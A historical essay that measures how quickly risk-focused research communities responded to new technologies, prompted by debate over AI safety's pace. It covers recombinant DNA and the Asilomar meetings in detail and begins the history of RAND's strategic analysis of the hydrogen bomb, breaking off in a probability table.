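# How quickly risk-focused research communities respond to new technologies

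## The question and the three research communities compared

When a new technology changes a danger, the researchers who worry about that danger have to change their work, which takes time. The United States built the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, and over the following decades engineers connected computers that had once stood alone in locked rooms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Historians can date how a group of researchers close to each of these advances reacted. How long did those groups take to respond, and is a delay of several years normal?

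AI researchers ask this because critics say their own safety field was slow. AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, took shape before deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) came to dominate the rest of AI. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the field's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubted neural networks for years, as mainstream AI researchers then did. Collier adds that the core argument of his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stayed the same when the technology changed. Cannell goes further in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, saying that Yudkowsky "actively bet against" neural networks in choosing whom to hire. Ngo makes nearly the opposite complaint in *What Just Happened*, that the field gave up much of its early clarity to fit in with mainstream machine learning.

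Past cases can help assess the charge of slowness only if they resemble the new one. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. People in and around AI safety have tried to assemble one for a related question. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI, examined the 1975 meeting at which biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* collected further cases, among them the secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction that the physicist Leo Szilard filed in 1934. Both were searches for foresight, and one of their criteria was that people had begun to act at least fifteen years before the event they expected. Asilomar does poorly on that criterion. In announcing Grace's study, MIRI described the dangers behind the conference as "relatively immediate, rather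 than long-term", and added that they had turned out to be effectively nonexistent. The conference may still be a good example of speed, since a community can respond quickly without foresight and without being right about the danger.

### Five dated events

An enabling technology is a technical advance that makes new actions possible, and with them new dangers. A community's response to one can take many years, so the measured delay depends on which point in the response it is measured to. This report uses the same five events as reference points in every historical case. The table defines them and gives an invented example, in which the community is researchers who study building fires and the enabling technology is a cheap plastic foam for insulating walls.

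| Event | What counts | Invented example | Time from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The first event that shows the technology works | A firm insulates a house with the foam in 1960 | Start of the count |
| First warning | The first recorded statement by an informed person that the technology poses a specific danger | A chemist writes in 1958 that burning foam will give off poisonous smoke | −2 years |
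| First joint act | The first step by a group in the community, such as a letter, a pause, a study team or a new body | Fire researchers set up a study team in 1963 | 3 years |
| Reorientation | The point at which the new technology becomes a main subject of the community's research | Foam fires fill much of the annual fire-research meeting in 1967 | 7 years |
| Protection in general use | The point at which a safeguard is in force or in ordinary use, beyond being proposed | A national building code bans untreated foam in 1972 | 12 years |

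The response lag is the time from the demonstration to one of the other four events. It is negative if that event came first, as the chemist's warning did. A lag means very little unless that event is named. By choosing different events, an admirer of these fire researchers could accurately report a lag of three years and a critic a lag of twelve.

Some of the dates are firmer than others. Letters and committees usually leave documents that give the day and month. Reorientation is harder to date because it is a matter of degree and nobody announces it. A historian has to judge when a subject became a main one from what people published, what they met to discuss and what they had money to study. The demonstration can also be hard to date, since a technology may work on a laboratory bench years before it works anywhere else. This report uses the first event that showed the technology working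 at all, even if the device had no practical use.

### Molecular biologists and recombinant DNA

DNA is a long molecule with two strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, written A, C, G and T. An A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G. The order of the bases determines which proteins a cell makes, and this code is nearly the same in all living things, so a stretch of DNA from one species can work inside another.

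To move such a stretch, a biologist has to cut DNA at a known place and then join the pieces. Restriction enzymes, which are proteins from bacteria, do the cutting, and each kind cuts wherever a particular short run of bases occurs. The most important was EcoRI, which a doctoral student at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated in the spring of 1972 (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). EcoRI cuts the two strands of the sequence GAATTC a few bases apart, which leaves each end with a short single-stranded tail reading AATT. Any two of these tails can pair, so a biologist can cut DNA from a virus and DNA from a bacterium with the same enzyme, mix the pieces, wait for the "sticky" ends to pair, and seal the joints with a second enzyme, a ligase.

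Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms in the laboratory. Lukiw (2023), in *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg (1926–2023)*, credits Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, with the first such molecule, which his laboratory described in late 1972. It combined DNA from *Escherichia coli*, a human gut bacterium, with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus. Berg's group joined the two by a more laborious method than the one that EcoRI's sticky ends soon made possible.

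Once the DNA is joined, bacteria can copy it. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy as they multiply. If a biologist splices a foreign piece into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants carry the foreign piece too, and by the next morning there can be billions of them. This copying also caused fear, because bacteria, unlike a spilled chemical, might not get weaker as they spread. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in people. Grace cites cancer-causing gut bacteria as a prominent example of scientists' worries at the time; drug-resistant microbes were another.

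The biologists were closer to their technology than the other two communities were to theirs, because they had made it. They had not organised themselves around any risk. Microbiologists were trained to treat disease-causing organisms with respect, but the biochemists and geneticists who had moved into the field often were not, and many had received only "rudimentary instruction in handling pathogens", in Fredrickson's words. They handled viruses on open tables and moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a plug of cotton between the liquid and the mouth. What worries they had were mostly about rival laboratories. The argument over recombinant DNA turned some of the biologists into a community concerned with a danger, so their response lag partly measures how long that community took to form.

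Makers have the advantage of knowing what is coming, because they are planning it. Berg lectured on the SV40 molecule at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, more than a year before publication, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes his recollection that about eighty people there sat up until around midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. Makers can also stop, and Berg put off the next step of the experiment. But they are then restricting themselves, and by accepting limits they put at risk their freedom to govern their own research, which Fredrickson regards as the central theme of the whole affair.

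### Nuclear strategists and the hydrogen bomb

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. This chain reaction continues until the bomb blows apart. Engineers can make such a bomb bigger only up to a point, because too much of the material in one place starts the reaction too early.

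Fusion, the reverse of fission, joins light nuclei, those of heavy forms of hydrogen, into heavier ones and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other strongly, so they join only under enormous heat and pressure, and in the early 1950s only a fission bomb could supply both on Earth. By the spring of 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had a design that used one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) describes how radiation from an exploding fission bomb compresses a separate capsule containing fusion fuel and more fissionable material. Fusion fuel does not explode merely because there is a lot of it, so a designer can add more to get a larger explosion. A bomb that gets much of its energy from fusion is called a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb.

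The Nagasaki bomb released about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, or 20 kilotons. In July 1952 RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, passed on a Los Alamos forecast of yields from 1 to 25 megatons, or 50 to 1,250 times as much. The comparison with Nagasaki overstates the jump, because fission bombs had improved since then, and RAND thought that 500 kilotons was already within reach and 1,000 probably would be. Damage also grows more slowly than energy. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure rises roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb with 1,250 times the energy produces the same pressure about eleven times as far away, over an area about 116 times as large.

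That was still enough to change what a bomb was for. RAND calculated the chance of destroying a sturdy target, such as a steel plant, when half the bombs fell more than 8,000 feet away from it. The chance was 0.05 with a 150-kiloton bomb, 0.5 with a 5-megaton bomb and 0.8 with a 25-megaton bomb. Aim hardly mattered any more, and the bomb would also destroy the area around the plant. A 25-megaton bomb would demolish housing more than seven miles away. RAND also expected the new bombs to need only about twice as much scarce material as the standard atomic bomb.

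The strategists did not help design these weapons. They were analysts who worked out what a weapon would mean for war plans, cities and diplomacy, and RAND employed several of the best known. They studied nuclear war before the hydrogen bomb existed, so they were already a community organised around a risk, but they lacked first-hand knowledge. RAND's study began when Los Alamos gave it some data late in 1951, and the numbers were uncertain enough that RAND had to withdraw an earlier estimate of its own, which had seriously overstated the gamma radiation. *Military Implications of Nuclear Weapon Developments* (Brodie, 1953) set out similar details, which were second-hand but necessary: whether existing aircraft could carry the bombs, how large the yields might be, and what each bomb would cost to make.

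Analysts with access to a technology's makers could still respond before the event. The RAND team briefed the Air Staff in March 1952, eight months before the first full test of the design, so at least one of the strategists' lags is negative.

These analysts responded to a danger without opposing the technology. The July report warned that "total victory might become an obsolete concept", but it closed by urging the United States to develop thermonuclear weapons as fast as possible. The five events record whether a community turned its attention and work to something new, not whether the direction it took was wise.

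### Security researchers and the computer network

A stand-alone computer receives only what someone brings to it. To steal or damage its files, an intruder has to reach the machine or get someone else to load a tape or disk, and a locked door keeps most people out. Computers shared through terminals were an intermediate case, because one user might get into another's files, but the owner at least had a list of the users.

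A network allows people to attack a computer from a distance. Programs on each machine wait for messages from other machines and act on what arrives. On an open network such as the internet, almost anyone can connect a computer and send messages to almost any other, and the owner of the receiving machine may not know who sent them. Suppose the program that handles incoming mail contains a mistake, so that an overlong message spills into the wrong part of the computer's memory and the machine begins to carry out commands hidden in the message. A stranger on another continent can then do what once required a key to the room. If the commands include an instruction to send the same message to other machines, the attack spreads without anyone directing it, and security researchers call such a program a worm. The number of pairs of machines between which an attack could pass grows much faster than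 the number of machines. Ten connected machines form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

Computer security researchers, like the strategists, had organised themselves around a risk, in their case the theft, alteration or loss of information held on computers. They mostly defended systems that other people had built, usually to be fast, cheap or easy to share, although some engineers who designed networks also wrote about how to protect them. The defenders usually started work after the design choices had been made, and they faced opponents who changed their methods whenever a defence worked.

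A biologist who thinks an experiment too dangerous can leave it undone, but security researchers depend on other people to put their protections into use. When they publish a repair for a flaw, the manufacturer has to build it in and then thousands or millions of owners have to install it. Few of those people belong to the research community or read its papers. The strategists were in a similar position, because only governments could move bombers or build shelters. For both groups, a long wait for the last of the five events, protection in general use, may be due more to manufacturers or governments than to the researchers. The first joint act and reorientation are better measures of the researchers' own speed.

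## Recombinant DNA: from a telephone call in 1971 to federal guidelines in 1976

Biologists began to argue about recombinant DNA a few months before anyone had made any. Within five years they had stopped some of their own experiments, held two conferences and referred the problem to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, which turned their advice into rules. The dates of the five events are below.

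| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 28 June 1971 | Robert Pollack telephones Paul Berg about a plan to put tumour-virus genes into gut bacteria |
| Demonstration | October 1971 | David Jackson, in Berg's laboratory, joins DNA from the virus SV40 to a bacterial plasmid |
| First joint act | 15 June 1973 | Biologists at a conference in New Hampshire vote to ask for a study of the hazards |
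| Reorientation | February 1975 | The hazards occupy about 150 people, most of them leading molecular biologists, at the second Asilomar meeting |
| Protection in general use | 28 February 1975 (interim rules); 23 June 1976 (full guidelines) | NIH imposes safety conditions on the research it funds |

Many accounts start later than October 1971. Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, dates the birth of recombinant DNA to the summer of 1973, when biologists learned of a much easier method. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, also starts in 1973 and calls the response "remarkably swift". If the technology is dated to 1973, the biologists' response looks even faster, and the first warning came two years before the technology.

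### A student's plan and a telephone call

Janet Mertz joined Berg's laboratory at Stanford as a graduate student in December 1970. She planned to attach DNA from SV40 to a plasmid and put the plasmid into *E. coli*, so that the bacteria would make many copies of chosen parts of the virus. She could then return the copies to mammalian cells and find out what each gene did, including which ones helped to cause tumours. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), by June 1971 she could already get a purified plasmid back into *E. coli*, one of the two steps needed to copy the viral DNA in bacteria.

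Mertz had little experience of growing animal cells, so Berg recommended her for a three-week course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, taught by Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist. When Pollack led a class discussion about safety, Mertz described her plan to put SV40 into a gut bacterium. The plan alarmed him because SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. On Monday 28 June he telephoned Berg and urged him to stop.

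Neither man knew whether the danger was real. Several million people had already received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccine. Nobody had seen a rise in cancer among them, though the checks had not been very thorough.

The matter could easily have ended with that call, because Pollack had no authority over Berg, a professor at another institution who at first saw no real danger. Grace reports that Pollack later admitted he would probably have explained the worry away if his own work had been at stake. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg and visited virologists at NIH, whose building was dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases during their research. By the autumn he had decided to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

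Mertz had also told Berg that she would not continue, and she had reasons besides the risk of infection. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she had taken a course that covered the possible military and eugenic uses of gene manipulation, and she thought society, rather than scientists, should decide whether to develop it.

The postponement covered only the last step of the plan. In October 1971 Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher, joined SV40 DNA to the plasmid in a test tube, but nobody in the laboratory put the result into a living cell. The following spring Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, discovered EcoRI's sticky ends, and by June 1972 she had used the enzyme to make the SV40 plasmid far more easily. At a meeting that August someone asked whether she had tried the plasmid in *E. coli*. She said she had sterilised it instead. Yi thinks she gave up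 a very real chance of being the first person to clone a gene (get bacteria to copy it).

### The first Asilomar meeting, January 1973

Berg had asked Pollack to help him organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. It took place on 22–24 January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute paid for it. About 100 scientists came, nearly all of them American, and the organisers did not invite the press.

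The participants reviewed the evidence that viruses handled in laboratories caused cancer in people and found no proven case. Yi describes the meeting as about recombinant DNA work with such viruses, but Fredrickson notes that the published proceedings never mention recombinant DNA experiments. The meeting is therefore a weak candidate for the first joint act, though it served as preparation, on a related subject and with many of the same people.

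The meeting could also have made the issue seem less urgent. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist and one of the most cautious people in the field, left less worried about laboratory viruses. Other participants worried about the cost of safer laboratories. Francis Black of Yale said that if five or ten people died, this "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, rejected this because the people who died might have had nothing to do with the research.

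Berg kept pursuing the subject. Around the time of the meeting he had his staff's blood tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40. Nobody was ill, but the virus had plainly been getting out of the glassware.

### An announcement and a vote

While Berg held back, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer went ahead with different DNA. Cohen, also at Stanford, studied plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco was a major source of EcoRI. At a conference in Hawaii in November 1972, they agreed to work together, and by March 1973 they had joined two resistance plasmids and got *E. coli* to copy the combination. Yi argues that the halt to tumour-virus experiments had given them an opportunity.

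Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until he and Boyer published it, but Boyer revealed it in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal week-long meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience called out that researchers could now combine any DNA. Late that afternoon, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards.

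Singer and Söll put the matter first on the agenda for Friday morning, the last half-day of the conference. Within about half an hour, the remaining attendees had voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish the request. If Boyer had not mentioned the method at the conference, most of them would probably have read about it in a journal in November, when they were back in separate laboratories and could not vote on a response together.

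Singer and Söll wrote that "no hazard has yet been established" and asked only that, as a matter of prudence, someone seriously consider the possibility. *Science* printed their letter in September.

Baltimore recalls that the Academy "was slow to respond". Its president passed the letter to a newly formed division, whose committee asked Singer in September who should lead a study. She suggested Berg, who in January 1974 proposed a one-day planning meeting. He held it in April, ten months after the vote. This was the longest quiet stretch in the sequence, but research continued during it. By October 1973, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to get *E. coli* to copy DNA from a frog. Berg learned of the experiment only after it had succeeded. The result indicated that bacteria could carry animal genes, and Yi thinks it prompted the committee's next steps.

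### The pause

Seven scientists met at MIT on 17 April 1974: Berg, Watson, David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. As Berg remembered it, Zinder said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they did so, in a letter that Cohen, Boyer, Davis and a fourth colleague also signed. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

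- making plasmids that would carry antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce a toxin into bacteria that lacked them, or that would combine resistances in ways not found in nature;
- attaching DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

All other experiments could continue. The committee asked only for care in joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, as Morrow had done, because animal cells contain stretches of DNA resembling that of tumour viruses. Grace notes that the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The committee also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee, which the government did on 7 October, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. A scientist who stopped work in July could therefore expect a decision within months.

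No one had the power to enforce the pause, and some people resented it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, thought the letter pompous. A word missing from the version in *Nature* also made the committee seem to want to ban research he had done for years. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama wanted tighter limits. He stopped his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page argument for stricter rules.

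Grace found that everyone observed the pause, and Baltimore says the only known violations were in the Soviet Union. Compliance was not guaranteed. Lewis had earlier persuaded NIH to share some hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, and a number of them broke it. Unlike that agreement, the pause was public, and the people with most to gain from breaking it had signed it.

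### The second Asilomar meeting, February 1975

About 150 people came to Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, most of them American scientists whom Berg had chosen. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened the meeting by telling the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

They nearly failed. Three working groups had drafted proposals, each for a different kind of DNA, and the drafts did not fit together. The plasmid group wanted a long, strict classification of experiments. All but one of the animal-virus group thought existing precautions for work on cancer viruses would be enough for most purposes. The exception, Lewis, filed his own one-page report asking that the experiments wait for bacteria and plasmids that would be safe if they escaped. Watson demanded an end to the pause he had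 helped start, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged the meeting to consider crippling the bacteria and plasmids so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists liked having something to build better than a list of prohibitions, and one group stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers frightened them. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, talked about negligence and liability, and mentioned that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

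The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes the next morning, but Brenner called for one on whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg.

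Grace relays a harsher account by the writer Henry Bourne, based on what Cohen and Boyer told him. It says scientists were afraid to speak or vote honestly. Cohen and Boyer disliked the process, so their version deserves some caution, but the organisers did control the text and kept editing it after the vote.

The plasmid group had estimated how unlikely it was that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, would become a dangerous germ or pass its new genes to other bacteria, but participants were too rushed to take this in. Biologists did not dismiss the danger until a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977.

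February 1975 is also only an approximate date for reorientation. The leading biologists had spent much of their time on the hazards since the previous autumn, but few of them ever did experiments on hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, conceded that people who built recombinant molecules did not generally study how bacteria survive in the wild and would need to work with people who did.

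### Matching containment to risk

The biologists could not measure the risks, so they ranked them by judgement and tied the precautions to the ranking. Berg and colleagues wrote in their summary that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and that it should start strict and change as knowledge improved. They described four levels of containment. For minimal-risk work, laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench were enough. High-risk work needed air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of all liquid waste and exhaust air.

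DNA from mammals and birds seemed more likely than other DNA to carry a virus that could infect people, so Berg and colleagues wanted anyone cloning random pieces of it to use weakened bacteria in a moderate-risk laboratory, with filters and lowered air pressure. Frog DNA could go into the safest bacteria available in a low-risk laboratory. They wanted researchers to postpone a few experiments, including cloning toxin genes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made something harmful.

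On 28 February, the day after the conference, the NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Turning it into detailed guidelines took sixteen months. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, records that the committee circulated a draft in July 1975 and that 49 biologists signed a letter in August complaining that it weakened what they had agreed at Asilomar. The committee produced a stricter version in December. NIH heard public comment in February 1976, and some commentators urged a formal study of the environmental effects. Under the law, such a study was meant to come before the decision. In NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), officials explained that they had not waited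 because it would have taken months, and dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while there were no guidelines.

The guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976, and NIH (1976) described them in its announcement as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that each permitted experiment with *E. coli* got a physical grade and a biological grade. The physical grades ran from P1, ordinary good practice in handling microbes, to P4, a sealed and isolated laboratory. The biological grades ran from EK1, the K-12 strain with existing plasmids or viruses, to EK3. For EK2, scientists had to alter the bacteria or plasmids and show in laboratory tests that almost none of the foreign DNA would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals, including primates or people.

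Physical and biological containment back each other up. As a made-up example, if one bacterium in a million escaped the room, one in a million could live outside it, and the two failures were independent, only one in a trillion would do both. In principle, a laboratory could also use a weaker strain so that it could work in a cheaper room. But the weakened strains were slow to arrive. By January 1977, NIH had approved only a handful of EK2 combinations, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

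According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines at first bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to require the scientists they funded to follow them too, but the guidelines were never law, so a company spending its own money was free to ignore them.

### Why the biologists moved quickly

Being close to the technology helped twice. Pollack heard of Mertz's plan from Mertz, and the audience in New Hampshire heard of the new method from one of its inventors. Nobody had to persuade the field that the technology was real. An outsider with the same worry would have had to wait for the papers and then convince the scientists who wrote them.

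The field was also small enough for a few people to reach most of it. One man could draw up the guest list for both Asilomar meetings, and the Academy's committee began with seven people who knew one another's work. Grace reports that the British astronomer Martin Rees suspects this made voluntary agreement easier than it would be now. Grace also quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky's remark that the signatures on the July 1974 letter read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". A young scientist who ignored the pause would have defied the people who judged his grant applications and papers.

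In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, points out that most money for this research was federal and that scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing it. That risk helps to explain why the rules of 1975 and 1976 spread so fast, but not why the earlier pause held, since scientists faced no such threat then.

Fear of outside control had the same effect, and the lawyers at Asilomar used it effectively. Grace adds that earlier debates had prepared the biologists. Scientists had been arguing about their responsibilities since the atomic bomb and the Vietnam War, and Berg had discussed the ethics of the new biology over dinner at Singer's house in 1970, a year before Pollack called.

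### Speed without much foresight

Grace found that the Asilomar conference dealt with experiments people were ready to do at once. Baltimore told her that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off because they were busy with what was already possible. She found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years in advance, or that earlier work on its dangers had prepared people to respond.

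Yi's history qualifies this slightly. In November 1969 Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed joining genes from different organisms and using bacteria to make human hormones. But the first such molecule was made only two years later, and Lobban was thinking about uses rather than hazards.

Grace found scientists still divided over whether their predecessors should have known then that the hazards were almost nonexistent. Baltimore now thinks the guidelines were too strict. Walters defends the caution because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and he estimates that it delayed research by two or three years at most. However, NIH did not relax the rules substantially until the end of 1978, after the fear had faded, and Walters blames this partly on the lack of any clear procedure for revising them.

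It is less clear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace counts the pause, the conference and the guidelines as successes on their own terms, because scientists followed them. But the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. She also observes that halving the rate of escapes would be a real gain if the organism caused stomach aches, but nearly worthless if it could destroy civilisation, because it would only delay the disaster slightly.

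### What the biologists left out

The organisers got agreement in three and a half days partly by narrowing the agenda. Baltimore announced at the start that the conference would not discuss human genetic engineering or military uses of the technology. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, the MIT biologist whose course had influenced Mertz, but did not invite him after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The participants received copies, but the conference never formally discussed it. Krimsky objects that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do.

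Berg and Baltimore answered in interviews with Grace that the conference succeeded because they kept it to scientific questions. They do not recommend the method for mainly moral disputes, such as the one over stem cells, and Baltimore has since said that decisions about altering human genes need more public participation. This convincingly explains how 150 scientists reached agreement. They could also point out that weapons had another forum. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference.

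The reply is weaker for commerce, which some participants were already pursuing. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford applied for one on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause. The application named Cohen and Boyer as the inventors, and both had signed the letter that called for the pause.

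Other scientists were unhappy about the patent application. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the key experiments, refused to sign papers saying that they were not co-inventors. Two weeks before the Asilomar conference, Reimers reported that Stanford's biochemists were uneasy about how it would look to seek a patent while telling the rest of the field to "go slow". Berg knew about the application, and Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb's view that Berg feared publicity would derail the safety talks. At Asilomar, Cohen would not discuss the application when Helling asked about it. Cohen maintained that he would not profit personally, and later argued that Stanford could use the patent to promote safety by licensing only companies that followed the NIH guidelines.

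One group racing to clone the insulin gene, with money and prizes at stake, soon broke the rules. Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in a rival group at Boyer's own university, began to clone the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. Ullrich missed the fact that NIH had approved the plasmid but had not yet certified it for use. The group discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for weeks, long enough to show that one batch contained the insulin gene, and eventually destroyed the bacteria. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

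Observing the pause meant giving up a few experiments for some months, when hardly anyone expected to make money from them. Following the guidelines demanded more, for years, from people competing to develop a product. Grace reports that companies, which did not have to follow the guidelines, did so more carefully than most universities. Genentech had an extra reason to be careful. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one, so he hired chemists to build an artificial gene instead. The guidelines were strict about natural animal DNA because it might carry unknown viruses, a risk that DNA assembled by chemists did not pose. In 1978 Genentech's scientists and these chemists used the artificial gene to make human insulin in bacteria.

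## Nuclear strategy after the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1962

On 30 October 1949, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against building a hydrogen bomb, mainly because of what it would do to civilians. Nobody yet knew how to make one work, and the first test was three years away. RAND's strategists took up the subject two years after that recommendation, still before the test. Both groups worked in secret. Most of the public argument about strategy came after the test and continued into the 1960s.

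| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Late 1944; 30 October 1949 | Wartime advisers mention the danger in secret papers; the AEC's advisers object to the bomb outright |
| First joint act | March 1952 | A RAND study team reports to the Air Staff |
| Demonstration | 1 November 1952 | The United States sets off a thermonuclear device, Mike, at Eniwetok in the Pacific |
| Reorientation | 1954 to 1957 | Thermonuclear war becomes a main subject of open writing on strategy |
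| Protection in general use | November 1960; June 1962 | The first submarine armed with Polaris missiles goes on patrol; President Kennedy orders coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe |

The table lists the strategists' first joint act. The date could instead be 1949, when the AEC's advisers also acted as a group, but most of those advisers were physicists and chemists, and the government had asked them whether to make a weapon.

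### The physicists' objections

Scientists had known about the danger of the hydrogen bomb for years. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the American work back to early 1942, when Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller discussed a fusion bomb over lunch. In the autumn of 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, hoped that the prospect of this weapon would persuade President Roosevelt to consider international control. That December a committee under the chemist Richard Tolman pointed out that an enemy with hydrogen bombs might decide a war in a single day, before declaring it, and recommended that the United States develop them.

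Few of the scientists held one position for long. Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer supported the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and by 1947 were supporting work on it again. They turned against it again in autumn 1949, just after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb and some officials proposed a crash programme in reply. Teller wanted the hydrogen bomb throughout. Galison and Bernstein object to histories that sort the scientists into two fixed camps. The changes of mind also make it hard to say when physicists as a group responded.

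An AEC memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* described the proposed weapon as able to obliterate 100 or more square miles. Most of the AEC's advisers thought that using it would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians". They were also alarmed by "the possible global effects of the radioactivity" (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). In a separate opinion, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Fermi nevertheless concluded, reluctantly, that the United States would have to build it if the Soviets did, while Oppenheimer and Conant opposed it even then. The advisers were not opposing nuclear weapons as such, since the General Advisory Committee (1949) attached these opinions to a report in which it doubted that the country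 was making enough material for fission bombs.

President Truman overruled the advisers and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. Many scientists complained that officials had settled the question in secret, though Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) published a staff study of the bomb and international control, which its chairman had ordered the previous autumn. The debate so far had mostly been about whether to have the bomb, but RAND began by asking what to do when both sides had it.

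### RAND's secret study

By March 1952, a few months after Los Alamos supplied the data, RAND's small team had briefed the Air Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the long-range bombers. In July the team wrote up its work in a summary report, R-237, and several technical memoranda. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, and his colleague William Capron wrote the memorandum on bombing and air defence, *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense* (1952). They apologised for its rough figures, saying they had lacked time, data and "conceptual tools".

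War plans at the time called for bombers to destroy particular factories and bases, so the team first asked how likely one bomb was to destroy one target. A "soft" target, such as a refinery, would collapse under 20 pounds per square inch of extra pressure. A "hard" one, such as some steel plants, would withstand anything up to 50. The other unknown was the bombers' aim. RAND gave these probabilities in R-237:

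| Target | Half the bombs fall within | 150 kilotons | 5 megatons | 25 megatons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 3,000 feet | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Soft | 8,000 feet | 0.13 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 3,000 feet | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
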